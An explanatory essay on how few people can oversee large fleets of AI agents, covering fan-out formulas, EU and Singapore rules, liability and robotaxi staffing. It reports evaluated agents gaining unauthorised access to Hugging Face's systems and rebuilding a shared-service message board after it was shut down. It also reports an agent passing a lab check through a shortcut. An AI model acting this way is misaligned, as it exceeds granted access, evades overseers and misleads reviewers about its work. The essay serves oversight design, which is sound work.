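# Overseeing AI agents that vastly outnumber the people accountable for them

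## Why agents can outnumber the people who answer for them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by acting through software tools. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow might open the server logs, run a test, change a setting, and try something else if the change does not help. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. Organisations use agents to write software, serve customers, process documents and search scientific data. Because one person can start many agents, the people who must answer for what agents do are often far fewer than the agents themselves. The problem of oversight is then how a few people can direct, check and, if necessary, stop work they have no time to watch.

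Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Australian government commissioned, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results. A harness can also include an approval checkpoint, where the agent waits for a human to approve the next step.

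This loop makes an agent harder to vet than a normal program. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." An engineer can read a program before it runs, but an agent's steps do not exist until it runs, so beforehand the engineer can examine only the goal, the tools, the permissions and the model that will generate the steps.

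The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agents, and a fleet is all the agents that one deployer runs at a given time. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. According to R&D World, Claude Science, a research workbench from the AI company Anthropic, has a coordinating agent that starts specialist subagents for individual tasks and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before the user gets the result. A scientist who makes one request there may start several agents without choosing how many.

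Each task leaves a task record, a log of everything the agent saw and did, including its instructions, the files it opened, the commands it ran and the replies it got. A supervisor is anyone who answers agents' questions, watches them work or can stop them. A reviewer examines an action or a task record and judges it. The accountable person must answer for what an agent does, whether or not they watched it. In a small team, the same few people usually fill all three roles.

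### Why the numbers grow

A deployer with one working agent can add another for the price of the computing power, without recruiting or training anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof involved about 10,000 agents running at once, and that it took about 88 hours from when the first agents started. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That comes to a few hundred dollars per agent for a very capable model working on a very hard problem, and an agent that spends four minutes sorting an invoice costs far less.

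The same effort showed how fast a deployer can scale up. Nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on a smaller, related problem. When they solved it, OpenAI moved agents from other problems and gave them the result to build on. The whole effort, from first launch to proof, took place within one working week.

Agents can also multiply without a human choosing to add any. Foster points out that an agent may start child agents that outlive it, each with its own goal and accumulated context. If a person starts ten agents, each of these starts ten subagents, and each subagent starts ten more, the fleet has 1,110 agents, only ten of which the person started.

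Many subagents run for only minutes, which makes counting them awkward. A deployer that never runs more than 100 agents at once, but replaces each one after five minutes, can run 28,800 in 24 hours. Nobody gets to know such an agent the way a manager gets to know an employee, and by the time anyone has a question about its work, only the task record remains.

Human attention cannot grow in a comparable way. Foster judges that detailed supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds, so the supervisor's job becomes deciding which agents to look at. Fan-out, the number of agents one supervisor can serve before they begin to wait for attention, depends on the work, and starting more agents does not increase it.

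### Agents, actions and decisions

For anyone organising oversight, how many actions the agents take and how many decisions a human needs to make matter more than the number of agents, which reports about large fleets nearly always lead with. These three numbers can differ by orders of magnitude.

Anthropic's search of DNA databases, announced in September 2026, is a good case because figures for all three exist. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports around 950 agents. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), citing Anthropic's preprint, reports 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours with no human input. A session is one agent's complete run, and the sessions need not have overlapped, so far fewer than 949 agents may have been running at once. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it,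 and agents opened new tasks as they went. They processed 215.6 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and scored 3,564 candidate protein families.

People wrote one research brief at the start and had 19 reports to review at the end, about one for every 50 sessions. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human part as "only high-level direction". A small team can manage 19 reports, so a fleet of this size seems at first to have needed hardly any oversight.

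That conclusion depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents selected what went into the 19 reports, and if they passed over something interesting, the loss was a discovery that somebody else may make later. If the same number of agents were issuing refunds or editing medical records, the worry would be the cases that never reached a person. The number of human decisions a fleet needs depends on the harm its agents can do, and the number of agents is a poor guide to that harm. One agent with authority to make payments may require more human decisions in a day than those 949 sessions did.

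OpenAI's run had far more activity but, again, few human decisions. While solving the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, about 30,000 an hour, and produced about 130 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read it all. OpenAI's staff decided which versions of the problem to give to which groups of agents, when to move agents between groups, and when to pass useful findings from one group to another. They didn't need to read all the output to trust the answer, because another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

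Most work has no automatic checker. Reid and colleagues observe that software is the exception among practical fields because a program can test the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law only a qualified practitioner can judge whether the work is sound. In fields without automatic checks, people have to review the volume of work that agents produce.

Consumer agents can far outnumber the staff of the company that provides them. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in August 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Each account has a user who might notice if something went wrong, but Meta had only 66,775 employees in all roles at the end of September, or about one for every 150 accounts. Many accounts may sit idle, so fewer agents may be at work. Still, no team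 inside Meta could look at what each one does. How far the user, rather than the company, must answer for an agent's actions depends partly on the law.

The most quoted ratio of agents to owners comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that security researchers who got into the site's exposed database found 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The ratio deserves less weight than it usually gets, because anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and the site couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. The figure is therefore the number of registrations per owner, and nobody knows how many working agents a typical owner ran.

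### Five people and 2,000 agents

The calculations from here on use an invented example in which five people run a fleet of 2,000 agents. Each agent finishes 20 tasks a day, so the fleet produces 40,000 task records a day. A reviewer needs six minutes to read and judge one record, so reviewing them all would take 4,000 hours every day.

The five people can each give six hours a day to reviewing, which is 30 hours between them and enough for 300 records. The share they can read is

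(people × hours × 60 ÷ minutes per record) ÷ (agents × tasks per agent)

= (5 × 6 × 60 ÷ 6) ÷ (2,000 × 20) = 300 ÷ 40,000 = 0.75%.

Nobody reads the other 39,700 records. To read every record, the deployer would need 667 reviewers, one for every three agents, and would presumably lose most of the savings that made the agents attractive.

Doubling any term in the formula either doubles or halves the share. Doubling the team to ten people raises it to 1.5%, and starting another 2,000 agents brings it back to 0.75%. But hiring five competent reviewers takes months, while starting the agents takes an afternoon, so a deployer who relies on reading will tend to fall behind even with good intentions and a growing budget.

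Six minutes may be a fair figure for short office tasks, since a person reading 250 words a minute can cover 1,500 words, about three pages, in that time. Longer tasks leave much longer records. The sessions in Anthropic's DNA search averaged some 227,000 tokens, which would take a person more than eleven hours to read at the same rates. The true reading time could be well below this, because some of that total may be the same text processed repeatedly. Even so, when agents work for hours at a stretch, six minutes is only enough to skim the record or read a summary, so the 0.75% figure is somewhat generous.

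The example also leaves little time for human decisions. Suppose a person needs six minutes to settle an agent's question, the same time it takes to read a record. If agents raise a question in one of every 133 tasks, the five people spend all their reviewing time answering and have none left to read records. The oversight ratio, meaning the number of agents per supervisor on duty, is 400 when all five work at the same time. If they split the day into shifts so that somebody is always on duty, one supervisor may be responsible for all 2,000 agents.

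### Before, during and after

People can oversee an agent before it acts, while it acts, and after it has acted. The effort required at each stage grows with different factors, which gives a small team some flexibility.

Oversight before an agent acts means deciding what the agent is for, which tools and data it may use, how much it may spend, and whether it has passed its tests. The effort grows with the number of different designs. If the 2,000 agents are copies of four designs, the five people have four sets of permissions to think through, and another thousand copies add no work. The weakness, as Foster points out, is that nobody can inspect a course of action that does not exist yet, and proving that a model will never generate a harmful one may be impossible. He recommends enforcing the important limits outside the model, in small, trustworthy pieces of software such as a sandbox that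 confines the agent or a budget governor that cuts off its spending. A forbidden action then fails whatever the model proposes. This works for limits that someone can write down in advance, but it does little about an agent that stays within its permissions and does the job badly.

Oversight during the work includes approval checkpoints, watching live activity, answering questions and stopping an agent. The workload grows with the number of actions, and the agents set the pace. If the example fleet works around the clock, it finishes a task about every two seconds. A person who must approve each one either has no time to think or keeps the agents waiting. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they expect of systems with many agents. But only oversight during the work can catch a harmful action nobody foresaw in time to prevent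 it, so a deployer has good reason to save it for actions that cannot be undone.

Oversight after the fact means reading task records, tracing the causes of errors and correcting them. The work grows with the number of tasks, but reviewers can do it later and choose which records to read. They can also see how a task turned out, which a supervisor at a checkpoint cannot. However, they cannot recall a payment that has cleared or an email that a customer has read. Foster notes that when agents run continuously, people may notice a problem long after the decisions behind it, and perhaps no human was watching when the agent made them. If the error came from a setting that all 2,000 copies share, the other copies will have kept repeating it in the meantime.

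## Deciding who answers for the agents

If an agent makes a costly mistake while no human is watching, someone still has to repay the customer, explain the error and fix its cause. The deployer should decide who that is before the fleet starts, because what an agent does also depends on the developer who builds the model or agent software, the user who gives the agent its goal, and the supervisor on duty.

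Suppose some of the 2,000 agents in the example handle refunds, using a model the company rents from an AI developer. An employee in the complaints department tells them to clear a backlog, and by morning they have refunded 300 customers twice. Everyone involved could blame someone else with some justification. The developer did not decide to give the agents access to payments. The five-person team gave them access but did not write the instruction. The employee wrote a reasonable instruction and assumed the software would catch duplicates. The night supervisor had 2,000 agents to look after.

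*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls such fragmented responsibility the many-hands problem and argues that agents widen the existing gaps between what developers and deployers know. In the refund case, the developer has tested the model but never seen the company's refund rules. The company knows its rules but has little idea how the model will interpret "clear the backlog".

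Responsibility can also fall between teams inside one organisation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was both the developer of the models and their deployer in the evaluation. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) traces the warnings using OpenAI's technical report. Weeks before the breach, security responders noticed that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When heavy agent activity later disrupted the service, OpenAI took it offline, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board. They fixed a vulnerability and tightened access, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up a message board again.

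In this account, the staff dealt with the part of the problem they could see, but no one put the information together to decide what to do about the evaluation as a whole. Singh would give that decision to a safety team that could refuse permission to restart, and would have the company record its reasons. OpenAI has since said it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and who can let them resume. A team of five has fewer internal boundaries, but it can lose a warning at a shift handover just as easily.

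### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed oversight duties, but they cover only AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that certain EU laws already regulate, or a safety component of one (Annex I), or because of what people use it for (Annex III). The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

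Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Agents that sort invoices are probably not high-risk, but the same agents probably would be if they ranked job applicants. For this reason, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents into nine deployment categories and matches their actions to the rules those actions trigger. A general-purpose agent could become high-risk as soon as a user asks it to rank CVs, so someone at the deployer needs to watch for new uses as well as errors.

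The Act divides oversight between the "provider", who develops a system and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name, and the deployer. A company that builds its own agents can be both. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

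The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation of July 2026 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's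 *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated implementation timeline.

The preamble also explains a grace period. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system into service before the deadline, it can add more units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. If a copy of an agent counts as a unit, a company could start one copy before the deadline and add 1,999 later. Developers change agents often, so the exemption may not last long.

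Neither article sets a ratio of supervisors to systems or a minimum capacity for review. They require a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The rule doesn't limit how many matches the same two people may review in a day. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

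A regulator could still find a capacity requirement in the general wording. If one supervisor is responsible for 2,000 agents that rank job applicants, it is hard to argue that the agents are "effectively overseen", or that the oversight is commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy, as required. But without a number in the text, a deployer can't know in advance how many supervisors would satisfy the regulator.

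A deeper weakness, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, is that providers must design oversight measures and tell deployers about them, but nothing obliges deployers to put them into practice. This may go too far, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty clearly extends to complex oversight arrangements, and no court has settled the point. They make a stronger objection to Article 14, which they say assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse it. With many fast agents, people may be able to do neither.

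Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, has written guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends that organisations define responsibilities internally and with outside vendors, require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit the human oversight itself. The May 2026 version adds that organisations should track how often people override agents and how long they take to respond. Those two figures would help reveal an overloaded team. If reviewers approve everything within four seconds, the deployer has too few reviewers or is asking them the wrong questions. The framework is advice, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

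### When the nearest person takes the blame

A deployer can satisfy the wording of such rules by naming a supervisor and giving them a stop button. That supervisor may then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in a 2019 paper on accidents involving automated systems, called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

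The night supervisor in the refund case is in this position. During an eight-hour shift, the fleet finishes about 13,300 tasks. A supervisor who spent the whole shift reading task records would read 80 of them, or 0.6%. The night supervisor could have stopped the agents at any moment, but had almost no chance of learning that there was a reason to.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) sets out four conditions that a person needs for effective oversight. The first is knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The second is observation, the ability to see and understand the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output. The third is control, such as the power to limit the agent's tools and data or to require confirmation before certain actions. The fourth, which depends on the other three, is the ability to intervene in time by pausing, redirecting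 or shutting down the agent, or by undoing its work. Passi and Singh found that the companies building agents tend to supply ways to intervene but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

For evidence, Passi and Singh interviewed people who build, use and study agents, and observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform ordinary research tasks. The laboratory team ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined their outputs and logs afterward, rather than watching them work.

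In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The proper method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its result. A supervisor who saw only the output, or who saw the steps but did not know the laboratory's usual method, would have approved it.

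A study of this kind can show how oversight fails but not how often. It probably overstates how well human reviewers perform, because the laboratory team were specialists assigned to look for such errors, and they could take their time. Most supervisors of a working fleet will have less expertise in each task and far less time.

Even a trivial task can produce too much material to review. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to name two cities. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 29 minutes, nearly five times what the example allows for a whole task record.

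Whoever decided to run 2,000 agents with one person on duty at night should answer for the errors that the staffing made impossible to catch, because they had the information and the power to decide otherwise. Otherwise, if anyone who lacked the time or information to prevent a failure could decline to answer for it, nobody would answer for a large enough fleet. The supervisor should still answer for what a competent person could have noticed and done on that shift.

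### Borrowing a cap from other professions

In some professions, rules limit how many people or cases one person may oversee. Many American states, though not all, cap the number of pharmacy technicians one pharmacist may supervise at once, and the cap varies by state. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays an anaesthesiologist for "medical direction" of other anaesthesia staff only if the anaesthesiologist directs no more than four cases at once and personally takes part in the most demanding stages of each.

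A cap of four agents per person would require 500 supervisors for the example fleet, which would end the business. It would also be easy to evade, because five people could legally run 20 agents that each started 100 subagents the rule did not count, and the fleet would do the same work with the same risk. Even if the rule counted subagents, one agent could do the work of many by running faster or for longer. A cap works in a pharmacy because technicians all work at human speed, so limiting their number also limits how many prescriptions reach the pharmacist.

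Technicians also make mistakes differently from agents. Four technicians mostly make separate mistakes and may notice each other's, whereas five hundred copies of one agent can share a flaw and may all make the same mistake in the same hour. But a supervisor who finds the flaw in one copy knows to look for it in the rest.

A cap on the number of cases that need a person's judgment could carry over. The five people can settle 300 cases a day, so a rule could forbid the deployer from running any fleet that sends them more than that. The deployer could not get around this rule by merging or splitting agents, but it would still choose which cases need a person, and could comply by sending fewer. An outside body would have to define at least some of the cases that must go to a person, much as the anaesthesia rule specifies stages of a case that the anaesthesiologist cannot delegate.

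### Is ordinary liability enough?

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that more staff alone would not solve the problem. The law places duties on people and organisations, and courts usually decide long after the event whether they met those duties. Agents are too fast and too numerous for the responsible person to consider each act, or for a court to reconstruct them all later. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap, and expect it to be worst where agents from several organisations deal with one another.

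They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object linked to one or more identified legal persons. The responsible parties would write a "smart legal instrument", a contract or grant of authority that software can evaluate, and tie it to the agent cryptographically. Software would then check the agent's acts as they happen against the instrument and any legislation or court decisions then in force. Revoking the instrument would end the agent's authority.

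The accountable person would exercise much of their judgment in advance. An instrument for the refund agents might allow one refund per order, up to €200. The duplicate payments would have failed that check even though nobody was awake to notice them. Somebody still has to write the right rule, and Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the architecture's limits, along with participants who stay outside the framework. They leave empirical validation as an open question. A company could program the one-refund rule into its payment system today without the legal framework. AULA would add a record of who set the limit and with what authority, which other companies and courts could rely on.

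A simpler view is that existing liability law already gives deployers sufficient reason to supervise their agents. The deployer chooses how many agents to run and keeps the savings. If it also has to pay for the harm, it can decide for itself whether to hire more supervisors, buy insurance or run fewer agents. Courts and tribunals have tended to reject attempts to blame software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), for example, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

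Blycha and colleagues' account of the law also supports this view. A harm is foreseeable if its general kind is foreseeable, so a deployer can't escape liability by saying that nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent did. Company directors must also take reasonable steps to learn what their companies are doing, so not knowing about unapproved agents is a poor defence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The outcome may show how far existing law applies to developers.

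Blycha and colleagues reply that strict liability, under which a deployer pays whether or not it was careless, would deter companies from using agents unless they could also manage and insure the risk. Some people would count that as an advantage. If no insurer will cover a fleet, it may well be too large for the people running it. Their point about evidence is harder to answer. A victim has to notice the harm, find out whose agent caused it and prove the connection, and the deployer has to have enough money to pay. It may even be unclear whom to sue, since in *Mobley v Workday* (2024) an American court let a claim proceed on the theory that the vendor of a job-screening tool acted as the employer's agent.

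When a company's agents overpay its customers, ordinary liability rules make it fairly easy to identify who bears the loss. The case for something like AULA is stronger where agents from several companies interact, or where thousands of people each lose too little to complain. Under either arrangement, the organisation still has to decide which of its people should have acted.

### What to put in writing

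An organisation chart does not settle that question, although IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to one as proof that they have assigned oversight. Passi and Singh recommend specifying who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest an output before anyone relies on it. They also want deployers to make access to a vendor's incident records a condition of adopting its agents. If the 2,000 agents in the example are split equally among four designs, a written assignment for the 500 refund agents might look like this.

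| Item | Entry for the refund agents |
|---|---|
| Accountable person | The operations manager, with a named deputy for absences |
| Agents covered | Every copy of the refund design and every subagent that a copy starts |
| Supervisor on duty | One name for each shift, with a written handover that includes unresolved warnings |
| Powers | Stop any or all of the agents, revoke their credentials, order reruns, open any task record, block a payment, refuse to add copies |
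| Skills and training | Knows the refund rules, has seen examples of how these agents fail, and has practised stopping them |
| Time and capacity | Six hours a day, enough to read 60 of the 10,000 daily task records |
| Responsibility for what nobody reads | The director who approved the size of the fleet and the number of staff |
| Permission to restart | The operations manager, with written reasons, after hearing from everyone who reported a problem |
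| Outside parties | A contact at the model's developer, and the logs it must hand over after an incident |
| When to revise | The fleet grows by a quarter, the agents get a new tool, or users give them a new kind of work |

Managers may not like signing a document that states that 9,940 records go unread each day. But without that line, the operations manager appears to have accepted responsibility for reading all of them.

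## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

The written assignment names one supervisor for each shift. Whether that person can do the job depends on how often the agents need attention and how long they need it each time. Robotics researchers worked out how to calculate this in the early 2000s, when they wanted one person to run several robots at once. The same calculation works for software agents, as long as "needing attention" is defined carefully.

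### The fan-out formula

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with how long a person can afford to ignore a robot. A robot that has just received an instruction makes good progress for a while, then reaches the end of its route or runs into a tree and stops. Olsen and Goodrich choose a minimum acceptable level of performance, and neglect time is how long an ignored robot stays above it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to understand the problem and get the robot going again. Together they determine what share of one person's attention a robot uses up, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

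fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time.

A robot that runs for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of help uses a tenth of a person's time, so one person can run ten of them.

A year later Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a shorter form:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. If the robot keeps working during the interaction, activity time includes the interaction and both forms of the formula give ten. If the robot stands idle during the interaction, the shorter form gives nine. The difference is trivial for agents that seldom need help, and fan-out is roughly the time between interventions divided by the time each intervention takes.

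Olsen and Wood made the change because their first measurements of neglect time, taken by leaving robots alone in random places, were too high. Videotapes showed that people stepped in early because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. A supervisor who keeps checking on an agent that is doing fine lowers fan-out in the same way.

If each of the 2,000 agents in the example needs five minutes of a supervisor's time every four hours, the fan-out is 240 ÷ 5 = 48 agents per person. The fleet then needs at least 42 supervisors on duty at once (2,000 ÷ 48 = 41.7). If the agents run around the clock and each person can supervise for six hours a day, the deployer has to employ 168 people, not counting cover for weekends and holidays.

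The deployer has five people. If all five are on duty and spend 80% of their time answering questions, they supply four hours of attention per hour. Answering one question from each agent takes 2,000 × 5 minutes, or about 167 hours, so each agent can ask only about once every 42 hours while all five are at work. But together they work only 30 hours a day. Spread over 24 hours and again used at 80%, that comes to one hour of attention per hour, so each agent can ask about once a week.

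Faster agents can also lower fan-out. If a new model does the same work twice as fast and questions still arise once every three or four tasks, they come every two hours instead of every four, and fan-out falls from 48 to 24. With the same number of agents, the deployer gets twice the output but needs twice as many supervisors.

### What happened when researchers measured it

Olsen and Wood tested the formula on groups of eight people, who raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes. They offered cash prizes because some earlier participants had collected their pay without really trying. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood took the average number in motion as the fan-out. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit something, others bounced off obstacles, and the most advanced planned a path around whatever they could sense nearby.

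In a maze with 35% obstacles, one person could keep 1.5 simple robots, 2.9 bouncing robots or 5.1 planning robots moving. Cutting the obstacles to 22% raised the number of planning robots to 9.1. In the more crowded maze, a smaller display that made people scroll lowered the number of planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. When the simple robots moved three times as fast, the number one person could keep moving fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

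Interaction happens largely in a person's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly. They calculated interaction time from fan-out and activity time, then checked whether it was the same for all three kinds of robot, since all three had the same controls. Interaction times matched within statistical error in the first two competitions. With the scrolling display, interaction time was higher for the simple robots, and they concluded that the formula leaves something out, particularly when fan-out is very low.

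*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) summarises Olsen and Wood's work as finding a plateau at about eight robots, with diminishing returns beyond that. Olsen and Wood do not report a result of eight. Their results range from 0.9 to 9.1 robots, depending on the robot, the maze, the display and the speed. "Fewer than ten" is a fair summary for people who direct simulated robots one by one, but it is not a fixed limit of human attention, and there is little reason to expect it to hold for agents that sort invoices.

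The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich argue that it grows with the number of robots. A person has to choose which robot to attend to, understand its situation, work out what it should do and express that as a command. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and so does recovering the context of each robot, because more time has passed since the person last looked at it. They think this loss of context probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots become.

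A small effect of this kind adds up in a large fleet. Suppose that a question takes five minutes plus three seconds for every agent the supervisor looks after. Then fan-out, *n*, has to satisfy

*n* = 240 ÷ (5 + 0.05*n*),

which gives about 35 instead of 48, and the fleet needs 57 people on duty instead of 42.

### Output can rise while awareness falls

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula with what supervisors knew about their fleet. The researchers built a mixed-reality display for supervising drones that inspect buildings, and used the formula to choose which fleet sizes to test. From trial runs, they estimated that launching a recharged drone takes about 5 seconds of attention, flying one by hand out of trouble takes 38, and replanning a route takes 51. Weighted by how often each need arises, the average interaction takes 24.81 seconds. A drone needs attention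 every 263 seconds, so fan-out is 263 ÷ 24.81, or 10.6.

Six experienced pilots then ran simulated seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Xu and colleagues froze each mission three times and asked the pilots what was going on, for instance how many drones had stopped and why.

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
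| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

With ten drones, the pilots were still within the calculated fan-out, and each drone did nearly as much work as it had with five. But the pilots had lost about a quarter of their awareness of what the drones were doing. A manager who looked only at output would have seen it almost double and concluded that the pilots had capacity to spare. Output per drone was lower with 15, but even that may not reflect overload, because the drones covered about 480 of the mission's 532 points and may have been running out of buildings to inspect.

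With five drones the pilots improved routes, while with 15 they mostly waited for alerts. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it". Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound, because real drones have poor connections and pilots have more to lose. They treat five to ten as the practical range. Six people are too few to determine these numbers precisely, but the gap between output and awareness is a serious problem for anyone who sets a ratio by adding agents until productivity drops.

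### Commanding a hundred robots as a group

Much higher ratios come from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, in which teams tried to have one person command a large swarm of aerial and ground robots. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, an account of the system that Northrop Grumman built, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report that one user controlled 174 vehicles at the programme's final field experiment in November 2021. Adams and colleagues (2023) studied the programme in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and found that one person could supervise 100 robots, but that the person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

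In these trials, the user chose a tactic for a group of robots and software translated it into movements for each one, so nobody attended to 100 robots in turn. Taranta and colleagues point out that when a person commands robots separately, the effort grows at least in proportion to their number, and faster if the person also has to coordinate them. Commanding a group avoids most of that effort. The user can still be overloaded, because the groups run into unforeseen problems that one person has to handle.

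Becker and colleagues tested an extreme case in an online game where players steered up to 500 simulated robots with a single signal that moved them all. Players who had to push an object through a maze did best with around 130 robots. In another task, players who saw only the swarm's average position and spread finished faster than players who saw every robot. Some testers found it overwhelming to follow 100 robots individually.

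The five people in the example could likewise tell all 500 refund agents to stop paying refunds above €200, which would take no longer than telling five agents. But group commands don't help if the agents have 500 different questions about 500 customers. So the high ratios from swarm trials apply to directing agents that do the same thing, and are little help in estimating how many separate cases a person can judge.

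### What robotaxi staffing shows

Robotaxis carrying paying passengers are a case outside the laboratory. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 vehicles, close to the fan-out of 48 in the example.

The figure is for a narrow duty. Waymo's assistants answer requests from the vehicles and do not watch them. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle with no clear way past, it requests advice, which it can accept or reject. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, Waymo also said that an exchange typically lasts seconds and that the assistant then returns to a shared pool. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.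 If an exchange took 30 seconds, an assistant who did nothing else could serve 43 vehicles even if each sent a request about every 21 minutes.

Nobody outside Waymo can check how close its assistants come to that limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that information, outsiders can calculate a staffing ratio but not the fan-out, so they cannot tell whether the ratio is safe. Waymo also declined to give the senator its ratio of operators to vehicles, although it gave him the number of each.

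The companies' replies show that "remote assistance" covers different jobs. As a last resort, Tesla's operators may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, which requires their full attention. Aurora's operators may only advise its trucks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that a truck that gets no reply is designed to manoeuvre safely, such as by pulling off the freeway. One person can assist more vehicles if those vehicles can wait safely for help.

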